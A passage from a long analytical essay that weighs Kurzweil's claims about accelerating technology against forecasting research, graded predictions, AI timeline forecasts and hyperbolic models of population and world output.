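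Kurzweil could reply that the law is about computing as a whole and that parallel chips are the new method. That is reasonable, but it makes the law hard to test, because someone can nearly always find another measure that is still rising. A LessWrong review, *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, complains that he cherry-picked his examples and left out the many technologies that have broken the law. Passenger travel is one example, since nothing as fast replaced Concorde. Four successful handovers in computing are evidence that step 3 can happen, but Kurzweil gives no reason why it must.

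### The chart of ever closer milestones

For technology as a whole, Kurzweil relies on a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots how long ago each major event in the history of life and technology happened against the time until the next one. The gap is two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells, but only fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line.

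The journalist Kevin Drum noticed in 2005 that the line on Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the present. When he extended it for Washington Monthly, it implied that inventions as important as the computer should by then have been arriving about once a week. Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a line on this kind of chart, which he meant only as evidence of past acceleration. He was right that the chart can't be used to forecast, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present can't show future dates. But the years Drum added had already passed, and major inventions had not arrived at the rate the line implied.

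The writer Kevin Kelly goes further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, arguing that someone who drew the chart in 1800 would also have concluded that the singularity was about to happen.

Such a pattern could appear simply because people recall the recent past in finer detail. Suppose they list one great event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between events are then 9,000, 900 and 90 years. These gaps form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart, and on an ordinary scale the frequency of events rises steeply close to the present, whether or not technology has sped up. The personal computer and the Web look like separate milestones to people who remember both arriving, but a historian writing in the year 5000 might treat them as one.

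Kurzweil replies that the trend doesn't depend on his own choice of events. The Kurzweil Library's chapter combines fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and they show the same acceleration. This answers the suspicion that he picked events to suit his case. But combining lists only cancels errors that differ between lists, and these compilers were all looking back from roughly the same date. Two of the lists also came from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis.

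Kurzweil's modern lists can't settle whether the acceleration is real or only an effect of memory. Lists drawn up in earlier centuries would be a better test. If it is only an effect of memory, the events on a list from 1800 should crowd together just before 1800, as Kelly assumes they would. If the acceleration is real, even the most recent events on that list should be many decades apart.

Modis merged thirteen of the lists into 28 milestones, which Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, reanalysed. He found that an exponential, Kurzweil's word for the pattern, fits worse than a hyperbola:

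milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year).

Each gap is therefore about half the time left until 2029. The fit is nearly perfect, but memory would produce almost exactly the same shape, leading up to the present instead of 2029. Continuing the curve from the last milestone, which Modis dates to 1995, gives new milestones in about 2012, 2020 and 2024. Korotayev expects no explosion in 2029 and thinks the pace of change will probably begin to slow around then.

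Another problem is that the merged list includes the formation of the Milky Way and an asteroid collision, neither of which happened because one technology or organism supplied the tools for the next. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, also finds that cosmic development slowed for a few billion years early in the history of the universe, so technology could not have continued an unbroken acceleration.

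### Modis's forecast of a slowdown

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from the same 28 milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 were equally important. The complexity added is then inversely proportional to that time, so a milestone followed by a 50-year gap adds twice as much as one followed by a 100-year gap.

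In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) fits both a logistic curve and an exponential to the results and gives the dates each predicts.

| Milestone | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis wrote that none of the five milestones that the exponential forecast predicted had appeared, and that nothing since the 1990s compared with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He later revised this count in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025), which treats the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone of comparable importance. By this count, the logistic forecast placed the milestone ten years too late and the exponential forecast placed it fourteen years too early. The exponential forecast also predicted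 four other milestones that did not occur.

This counts against the exponential if one trusts Modis's judgment of what counts as a milestone. It is much weaker evidence for his other claim, that change has passed its peak. The exponential and the logistic fit the original data about equally well except at the last point, and the logistic reaches its midpoint (50.1% of the ceiling) at the 28th milestone, the last in the data. Forecasters who fit S-curves to unfinished growth tend to find the midpoint where their data end, whether or not a slowdown is coming.

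The new fit has the same weakness. Its peak again comes at the end of the series, at milestone 13.75 of 14. The series starts with the domestication of fire, and Modis formed the milestones by grouping 128 events, including 25 that ChatGPT supplied and he checked. He now expects the next milestone between 2050 and 2052.

### Allen and Greaves's "complexity brake"

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed step 1 in "The Singularity Isn't Near", a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. According to the AI Impacts summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argue that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To write that software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves did not expect any of these by 2045.

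They thought that a "complexity brake" would slow the science. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons. In terms of Kurzweil's model, each gain in knowledge makes the next one harder to achieve. Progress might then stay steady or even slow down, despite better microscopes and computers.

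Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month, in "Don't Underestimate the Singularity". He defended extrapolation by comparing technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour is predictable although the path of each molecule is not. He answered the charge that software lags behind hardware by citing a standard planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. This is a strong counterexample, but it comes from a well-defined kind of mathematics and may be weak evidence about software for general intelligence.

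Kurzweil's main argument about the brain was that its design must be much simpler than the finished organ, because the genome contains the design. He had made the same point to Kelly five years earlier in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006), which puts the compressed genome at 30 to 100 million bytes, about the size of a large computer program. This limits how much design there is to discover, but a short set of instructions can still be very hard to decipher, especially when the finished brain depends so much on how cells grow and on years of experience.

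Later events did not fit either side's argument well. The language models behind ChatGPT learn from huge amounts of text, and their designers did not need a detailed theory of the brain. So the complexity brake, even if it is real in neuroscience, did not stop AI from advancing. Kurzweil had allowed that useful algorithms could come from elsewhere, but he presented brain scanning as the surest route. In 2005 he expected a detailed understanding of every brain region within twenty years, which neuroscientists are still far from having.

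### A law about all technology

None of the five steps needs a machine that redesigns itself. Engineers do the inventing throughout, with better and better tools, as they did during the period covered by Kurzweil's 49 machines. The law is therefore a claim about broad acceleration, which needs evidence from many fields, but most of Kurzweil's precise measurements come from computing and a few closely related technologies, such as data storage and DNA sequencing.

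The Australian economist and blogger John Quiggin doubted that other fields were keeping up. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), he wrote that the book had "a high nonsense to signal ratio" and that he had seen little from biotechnology in recent decades to justify its claims about that field. He then wrote a full review, *Singularity draft review* (2005), and saw little need to change it when he republished it in *Singularity review repost* (2012).

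Economics offers a general reason to doubt that fast progress in one field will spread to all the others. If computing makes up a tenth of the cost of developing a drug, free computing cuts the cost by only a tenth. The company still has to run clinical trials, and patients take just as long to respond to treatment, so medicine can improve slowly even if computing improves a millionfold.

Kurzweil does bring in self-improvement when he describes what follows human-level AI. He imagines a thousand scientists with largely non-biological brains, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's scientists and working a thousand times faster. They would redesign their own thinking to become faster still. Once they worked a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress. This is recursive self-improvement, close to what Good described in 1965, and it does not follow from the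 five steps.

Kurzweil's calculations don't include recursive self-improvement. The essay's forecasts for 2049 and beyond come from the curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines, all of which people designed. If minds began to redesign themselves around 2029, computing should then improve faster than that curve, and the later milestones would arrive sooner than he forecast.

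## How do forecasters extrapolate technological trends, and how often are they right?

Kurzweil reached his dates by extending a curve of computer prices, and engineers and economists use the same method for much more modest forecasts. The US National Academies trace technology forecasting back more than a century but say it began to develop into a structured discipline only after the Second World War. Since then, forecasters have fitted curves to past data, questioned panels of experts and listed likely inventions. Researchers have checked many of these forecasts, but the accuracy they report depends a good deal on their method of checking.

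### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as a prediction by Intel's Gordon Moore that transistor counts would double every two years, but researchers now also use the name for the hypothesis that the cost of any technology falls exponentially with time:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−at),

where e is about 2.718 and a is the yearly rate of fall. Solar panels provide an example. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give a price of $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013 and a rate of fall of about 10% a year since 1980. The forecast for 2030, seventeen years later, is therefore 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15.

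Wright's law is older. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed, from his work on aeroplanes, that cost falls with cumulative production, meaning the number of units ever made:

cost = starting cost × (cumulative production ÷ starting cumulative production)^(−b).

The exponent b sets how much cheaper the product becomes each time cumulative production doubles. The usual explanation for the falling cost is that manufacturers learn by doing. Ford's Model T followed the law quite well for a time, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

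A forecaster who uses Wright's law also has to forecast production. Suppose solar panels become 20% cheaper each time cumulative production doubles, which happens every 2.2 years. Cumulative production then doubles 7.7 times by 2030, and the price falls to about $0.15, the same as under Moore's law. If cumulative production doubles only every 4.4 years, Wright's law gives $0.35, while Moore's law still gives $0.15. The choice between the laws matters for policy because a government that buys more panels brings the price down sooner under Wright's law but not under Moore's.

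### How well the curves have predicted costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies, ranging from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They used hindcasting, which means they fitted each law only to data from before a chosen past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. This is a much harder test than fitting a line to data the forecaster has already seen. One law, which combined Moore's with Wright's, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

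In the 2013 study, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The two were hard to tell apart because cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, and both laws predict the same costs under exponential growth. Forecast accuracy differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly better. When one law made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction.

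Errors were also larger for forecasts further into the future. Nagy and colleagues used data ending in 2009 to forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. They forecast 2 cents for 2030, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

Farmer and Lafond explain why errors grow in this way. The older approach treats each year's cost as scattered around a fixed line, so that after a bad year the cost goes straight back to the line. They instead treat progress as a random walk with drift, in which each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

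log of this year's cost = log of last year's cost − a + a random shock.

If a shortage makes panels 10% dearer this year, the forecast for every later year rises by 10% too. Forecasts then go wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, and the forecaster's estimate of a is slightly off, an error that repeats every year. Leaving aside a correction for short samples, the expected squared error h years ahead is

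K² × (h + h²/n),

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock and n is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the rate. The first term comes from the new shocks and the second from the wrong rate. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of K.

| Years ahead | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate estimated from 5 yearly changes | 1.1 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 10.0 |
| Rate estimated from 33 yearly changes | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.7 |

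Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, as predicted, but were larger than this simple version implies because a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next. After accounting for this, their method gives a central forecast of $0.15 per watt for the 2030 solar price, with a 95% range of about $0.02 to $1.18. They put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

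The test probably overstated how accurate the method would be in real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster in 1980 could not have known which ones to drop. Both teams also drew mainly on the same database, which contains technologies because someone had recorded their costs for years. Products that failed early are unlikely to be in it.

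### Why a steady rate is easier to support than a rising one

If the cost of a technology has fallen by 10% a year for decades, these tests support a forecast that it will keep falling at roughly that rate for another ten or twenty years. They are much weaker evidence on whether rates of improvement are rising, as acceleration in the strong sense requires. The random walk model uses one constant rate for each technology, and most of the records are too short and noisy to reveal a modest change in that rate.

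A change in how fast solar panel prices fall would have to be large to be detectable. The random variation from year to year is about one and a half times as large as the average yearly fall. If a statistician splits the 33 yearly changes into two halves and estimates a rate for each, chance alone will typically make the two rates differ by about five percentage points. The rate would have to double, from 10% to 20% a year, before the statistician could be reasonably confident that it had changed.

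If rates of improvement commonly rose, forecasts based on recent rates should have underestimated how far costs would fall. But Farmer and Lafond found that, more than about eleven years ahead, costs had usually fallen a little less than forecast. They had few technologies with records that long, so this is only weak evidence against a general acceleration. They also note that computing has improved faster than exponentially over very long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only over fifty years or less. Such a slow change would not show up in a twenty-year test.

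Production is riskier to extrapolate than cost, as Farmer and Lafond warned when they extended the growth of solar energy. The trend suggested that solar could supply 20% of energy consumption by 2027. That was far too high, since solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of energy use. An optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050, which looks too low because solar was already nearly halfway there in 2024.

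### Asking a panel of experts

Forecasters cannot extrapolate a price curve for an invention that does not exist yet, because they have no data. The Delphi technique, which began at the American research institute RAND in the late 1940s, uses expert opinion instead. The experts answer questionnaires separately, so that a persuasive speaker or a famous name cannot sway the group. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers and ask them to reconsider.

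The best-known early example is Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They approached about 150 people and received answers from 82, roughly half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels, on subjects such as automation, space and scientific breakthroughs, each answered four questionnaires about two months apart. The science panel went through these rounds:

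1. Members listed inventions that they thought the world urgently needed and could achieve within 50 years. The organisers condensed the answers into 49 items.
2. Members gave the probability that each item would arrive in each of several periods. From these answers the organisers worked out the year by which each person thought the item had an even chance of having arrived.
3. The organisers announced a consensus on ten items and asked dissenters for their reasons. They singled out another 17 for further questions, and reworded some that had seemed ambiguous.
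4. Members saw the majority view and the dissenters' reasons, and answered again.

Two items show how opinion moved. The brackets contain the middle half of the answers.

| Round | Chemical control of some hereditary defects | Wide, accepted use of drugs that change personality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2050 (1984–2050) |
| 3 | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1980–2033) |
| 4 | 2000 (1990–2010) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

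Across the study, the range of answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. But closer agreement did not necessarily make the experts more accurate. The panel's date for personality drugs moved forward by 67 years in a few months, and Gordon and Helmer could only guess whether this came from the arguments, the new wording or changes in who was answering. They had also told the science panel in the first questionnaire that the pace of innovation "has been steadily increasing", so that panel's forecasts are poor evidence that experts had reached that view independently.

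Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' answers into pictures of 1984 and 2000. They were right that surgeons would routinely transplant organs and that satellites would link the world's communications. They also expected a permanent base on the Moon by 1984, and crewed landings on Mars and power from nuclear fusion by 2000, none of which happened. The automation panel's final estimate was 1990 for a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150.

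The population forecast is the easiest to score. The panel deliberately chose figures below a simple extrapolation of past growth, predicting 4.3 billion people in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000. The actual populations were about 4.8 billion and 6.1 billion.

Gordon and Helmer said that their method could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs. The spread of the answers may be its more useful result. On average, the middle half of the answers spanned about as many years as there were between the study and the event's expected date. For an event expected in 2000, that range was 1988 to 2024. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, a paper from the research institute IIASA, argues that such forecasts are worthwhile if they help separate genuine uncertainty from uncertainty that planners could avoid. A planner in 1964 who saw that range would at least have known not to rely on the year 2000.

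### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank Kahn had co-founded, published *The Year 2000*. The book listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. They relied on their own judgement and several years of work at the institute, without fitting a curve or running a formal poll.

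Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade each forecast on the list from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. Fewer than half counted as accurate, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, puts the share at about 45%. Forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts and the many uses of lasers got the best grades, while those of human hibernation, excavation with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence got the worst.

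Accuracy varied widely between fields, and Albright found that forecasts about computers and communication stood out. The economist John Kay noticed a similar contrast in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He writes that someone in 1966 who extended the past pace of change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life would have expected far more than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics. Kay adds that automated shops were technically possible but customers did not want them.

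This is consistent with the good results for cost curves, which apply to products that people already make and buy. Forecasters who list future inventions also have to predict whether each one will work and whether anyone will want it.

Kahn and Wiener were also very confident, writing that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. That statement is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser found a clue in a second list of 25 "less likely" items, for which they would accept odds between five to one against and five to one on. Those odds correspond to probabilities of 17% to 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have thought each item on the main list was more than 83% likely. If so, they were badly overconfident. It is harder to say whether 45% is a poor score in itself, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same hundred items.

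Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found a similar figure for an earlier period. Fewer than half of the predictions Americans made in those years had come true or were on the way to doing so. Technical expertise made little difference to accuracy, and predictions of continuity were right about as often as predictions of change. Forecasts of a technology's social effects were less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself.

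### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In 1999 Kurzweil published detailed predictions for 2009 and 2019. He later scored his own predictions for 2009 at 102 correct out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%). Stuart Armstrong organised outside gradings, and his report, *Assessing Kurzweil*, concludes that Kurzweil could not claim an accuracy above 50%. Armstrong's own grades were the most generous. The harshest came from a group called Youtopia, which rated 30% of the predictions true or partly true, 57% false or partly false, and a little over 10% too unclear to decide.

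Armstrong still considered Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster who was very poor at judging his own record. He argued that many of the predictions were specific, so getting even 30% right was far better than chance. That is plausible, although nobody can say exactly how many open-ended predictions would come true by chance.

Volunteers later graded the predictions for 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

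| Grade | True | Weakly true | Cannot decide | Weakly false | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions | 12% | 12% | 10% | 15% | 52% |

One false prediction was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the user's eyes, realistic enough to make the caller seem present in the room. Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 did much worse than those for 2009, although he made them in the same year. This is consistent with forecasts becoming less accurate the further ahead they look, and also with Kurzweil overestimating the pace of change, since the gap between his forecasts and reality would then widen each year.

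### How the grading changes the score

In the table for 2019, 12% of the predictions are graded "true", and including the "weakly true" ones raises the score to 24%. A generous count that accepts every prediction the volunteers did not call plainly false gives 48%.

Scores also depend on the instructions given to the assessors. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told its volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. It also told them to take dates seriously, so a prediction of a major pandemic in 2018 would be false or weakly false, but a prediction of one "around 2018" would be true or weakly true. Under these rules, a forecaster can raise their score by adding safe predictions and vague dates, without knowing more about the future. Under Albright's averaging, a forecast would count as accurate if four of his eight experts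 gave it the top grade and the other four said it had not happened yet, because the average would be exactly 2.

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also found Kurzweil's predictions difficult to score. Forecasters who grade themselves can settle every doubtful case in their own favour. On his blog Hinesight, a futurist wrote that he and his colleagues had been about 67% accurate, and noted that Kurzweil claimed 78% of his predictions were fully right and only 3% wrong. He then found it sobering to reread Albright's paper, in which outsiders had graded the forecasts.

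People tend to repeat predictions that came true spectacularly or failed absurdly and forget the hundreds in between, which biases the sample of predictions available to grade. A comment on the forum post *Futurism's Track Record* therefore recommends using a fixed rule to choose which past predictions to study. Albright avoided selecting among Kahn and Wiener's predictions by grading their whole list, but the book it came from, *The Year 2000*, was one of the most famous of its kind. Forecasts from obscure books might have done better or worse.

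Forecasters who publish their predictions in advance can't quietly drop the ones that fail. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018, partly to temper what he saw as excessive excitement about technology. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) repeats his promise to review them every year for 32 years, though he scores them himself.

### Forecasts of AI, tested up to 2026

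Critics have often suggested that people who predict human-level AI place it conveniently within their own lifetimes. Kevin Kelly named this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. In 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested it on a collection of past AI forecasts. The law implies that the predicted dates should cluster shortly before the forecasters' expected deaths, but they found no such clustering. More than a third of the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made, which is near enough to matter but hard to refute soon.

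More recent forecasts have erred in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled amateur forecasters, said in 2026 that results on recent AI benchmarks (standard tests) suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Forecasts about jobs, companies or scientific discoveries take longer to check than forecasts about benchmarks, and experts who underestimated benchmark results may not have underestimated change in these other areas.

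The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the opposite error and predicted progress that was too fast. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over more and more AI research and soon becoming far more capable than people. When the group graded the scenario's figures for 2025, it estimated that real progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which it later revised to "more like 75%". An event that the scenario placed two years after the start would take about 37 months at 65% of the scenario's pace and 32 months at 75%.

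This self-assessment is unusually prompt and precise, but it covers only the early part of the scenario. The dramatic later events depend on AI research speeding up as AI systems do more of it. In the scenario, that effect was still small in 2025, so the grade mainly measures whether the group extended existing trends correctly and provides little evidence about whether the later speed-up will happen.

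## Has the whole of economic history been speeding up?

Records of a technology's cost rarely go back more than a few decades, and even Kurzweil's chart of computing machines covers little more than a century. A few researchers have instead fitted curves to thousands of years of history. Nobody measured technology over that span, so these researchers use world population or total economic output as a rough proxy. The best known of these curves reaches infinity on 13 November 2026.

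### The doomsday equation

Three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve to them:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

The exponent is close enough to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the hyperbola 1/(T − t), so each doubling takes about half the time remaining until T. The curve typically differed from the estimates by only about 7%.

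The exact day was a joke. The predicted date of 2026.87 had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, but it falls on a Friday the thirteenth, which was also von Foerster's birthday, according to the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020). TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* nevertheless presented him as the latest person to predict human extinction.

Von Foerster and colleagues had a serious argument for the curve. They proposed that people can act together against nature because they communicate, so a larger population would grow at a higher percentage rate. For other species, biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, which leads to a logistic curve. The group concluded that technology would always feed everyone and that our descendants would be "squeezed to death" instead.

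The table compares their formula with the actual population, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2026 (1 January) | 205 | about 8.3 |

World population stayed above the doomsday curve for more than thirty years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that it was still above the curve in 1994, halfway between the original paper's publication and its doomsday date. But by then growth had already stopped following the formula, which requires the growth rate to keep rising. The rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. In 1980 the formula required growth of 2.1% a year, but the population grew by 1.8% a year over the following decade. The total took longer to fall below the curve because it had started above it.

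Von Foerster and colleagues had drawn confidence from how stable their doomsday date was. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his time, could have predicted it to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The relationship, which had apparently held for nearly two thousand years, failed within a decade of publication.

### More people, more ideas

The paper described a pattern without an economic theory to explain it. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), arguing that more people have more ideas, which make it possible to feed more people.

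Let A be the level of technology. Suppose that food limits population, as Thomas Malthus argued, so that population is always proportional to A. Suppose also that everyone has the same chance of inventing something in a given year, and that each invention improves technology by a certain percentage. Each person then adds to A in proportion to A itself:

rate of change of A = constant × population × A.

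Since population is proportional to A, this becomes

rate of change of A = another constant × A².

This is the case r = 2 in Ord's equation, so technology grows hyperbolically and population grows with it.

The first of these equations is an idea production function, which gives the rate at which technology improves for a given research effort and existing level of technology. Here the research effort is the number of people. Population matters because any number of people can use the same idea. Once someone has invented the plough, every farmer can use the design, though each still needs a separate plough.

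Kremer assumes a fixed supply of land, so doubling the number of farmers less than doubles the harvest. If land accounts for a third of output, population rises with the cube of technology, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. The growth rate of population is still proportional to its size, as in the doomsday equation.

The relevant population in the model is everyone who can eventually learn from one another, which for most of history meant the people of a whole continent or more. The model therefore does not imply that populous countries should be rich. Belgium, for example, has few people but can use inventions from everywhere.

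Kremer also considered a more general equation that the economist Charles Jones had proposed:

rate of change of A = g × population^λ × A^φ.

The exponent λ measures how research output changes with the number of people. Extra people might add less than proportionally because they duplicate one another's work, or more because they can specialise. The exponent φ measures how existing technology affects new discoveries. If φ is 1, each idea improves technology by the same percentage. If φ is 0, each idea adds the same absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage as technology advances, so research productivity falls.

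Growth still accelerates even in that case. With λ = 1, φ = 0 and land's share of output at one third, the growth rate of population rises with the two-thirds power of population, which still produces a hyperbola. Ideas can become considerably harder to find without ending the acceleration, as long as every improvement still leads to more people.

Technology might instead have accelerated regardless of population, with each invention making the next one easier. Kremer calculated that φ would then have to be about 4. At that value, the rough doubling of technology after the Second World War should have made its growth rate eight times higher, but no such increase occurred.

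### Testing the loop

Kremer tested his model against population estimates going back a million years. If growth rates rise in proportion to population, dividing the growth rate by the population should give the same number in every period.

| Year | Population (millions) | Yearly growth until next estimate | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.33% |
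| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.41% |

The last column varies by a factor of about three while population grows a thousandfold. The relationship is much rougher over shorter periods, and by these estimates population did not grow at all between AD 200 and 400.

A correlation over time can't show that population caused the acceleration, since other things also grew. Kremer therefore looked for places that had developed separately. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have been more technologically advanced when Europeans restored contact.

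By about 1500, the regions' ranking in technology matched their ranking in size. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, with their cities and elaborate calendars, then Australia. Tasmania came last. Its people had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Flinders Island is much smaller than Tasmania, and its last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. Kremer puts the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into this order by luck at 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 if Flinders Island counts as a fifth.

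He also predicted population densities, choosing the strength of the feedback so that the model gave the right figure for the Old World.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model's predicted population density is about right for Australia and Tasmania but less than a sixth of the actual density for the Americas. For the model to reach the Old World's density by 1500, Kremer also had to make the feedback about six times as strong as he had estimated from the history of world population. He suggests that the figures for 10,000 BC may be too low, or the simple version of the idea production function may be wrong.

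This test is more persuasive than the correlation over time, because an acceleration independent of population would have been the same everywhere. But it has only four or five cases. Larger land masses also tend to have more plants and animals worth domesticating, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference.

### Hanson's separate eras

For most of history, population is a reasonable gauge of output because people lived close to subsistence and better technology mainly led to more people. In the last two centuries, income per person has also risen, so later researchers have studied world output directly. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took, starting from the year 0.

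| Doubling ended in | 1000 | 1570 | 1765 | 1860 | 1900 | 1940 | 1960 | 1975 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years taken | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

These figures might come from a single hyperbolic growth trend that stalled in the 1970s, or from an economy that grew at one steady rate for a long time and then moved to a much faster one.

The economist Robin Hanson worked out this alternative in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). He described two million years of world output as a succession of exponential "growth modes". The hunting economy doubled about every 224,000 years and the farming economy about every 909 years. The industrial economy has doubled about every 15 years, although Hanson's preferred version treats this as part of a slow transition to a doubling time of 6.3 years.

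In that version, his curve missed the data by 1.7% on average, while the best hyperbola missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hyperbola, because his curve has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three.

Hanson then asked what would follow if another mode began. He treated the evolution of animal brains as an earlier mode, and hunting output grew roughly 160 times faster than those brains had evolved. Farming was about 240 times faster than hunting, and industry about 150 times faster than farming. Dividing 6.3 years by each of these figures gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. His dates for the transition varied much more. In his preferred version, two of the six dates had already passed, three fell between 2067 and 2075, and the last was 2120.

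Hanson called the estimate of the growth rate "remarkably precise", but it rests on only three ratios, one of which compares the size of an economy with the size of animals' brains. A different version of his model, which adds four exponentials, gives possible doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years. He later gave a looser forecast in *Testing My Growth Model*, of an economy that doubles every month or faster, and acknowledged that the data on the early eras are "pretty poor".

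Hanson checked both versions by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that world output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and his preferred version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. Growth since 2000 also fits the preferred version poorly. Its doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of more than 11% a year, and the growth rate should have risen much of the way to that level by 2020, but world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

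### Roodman's random hyperbola

Wars, plagues and lucky inventions keep world output from following a smooth curve. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) includes such events in a hyperbolic model of output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know whether growth might accelerate again.

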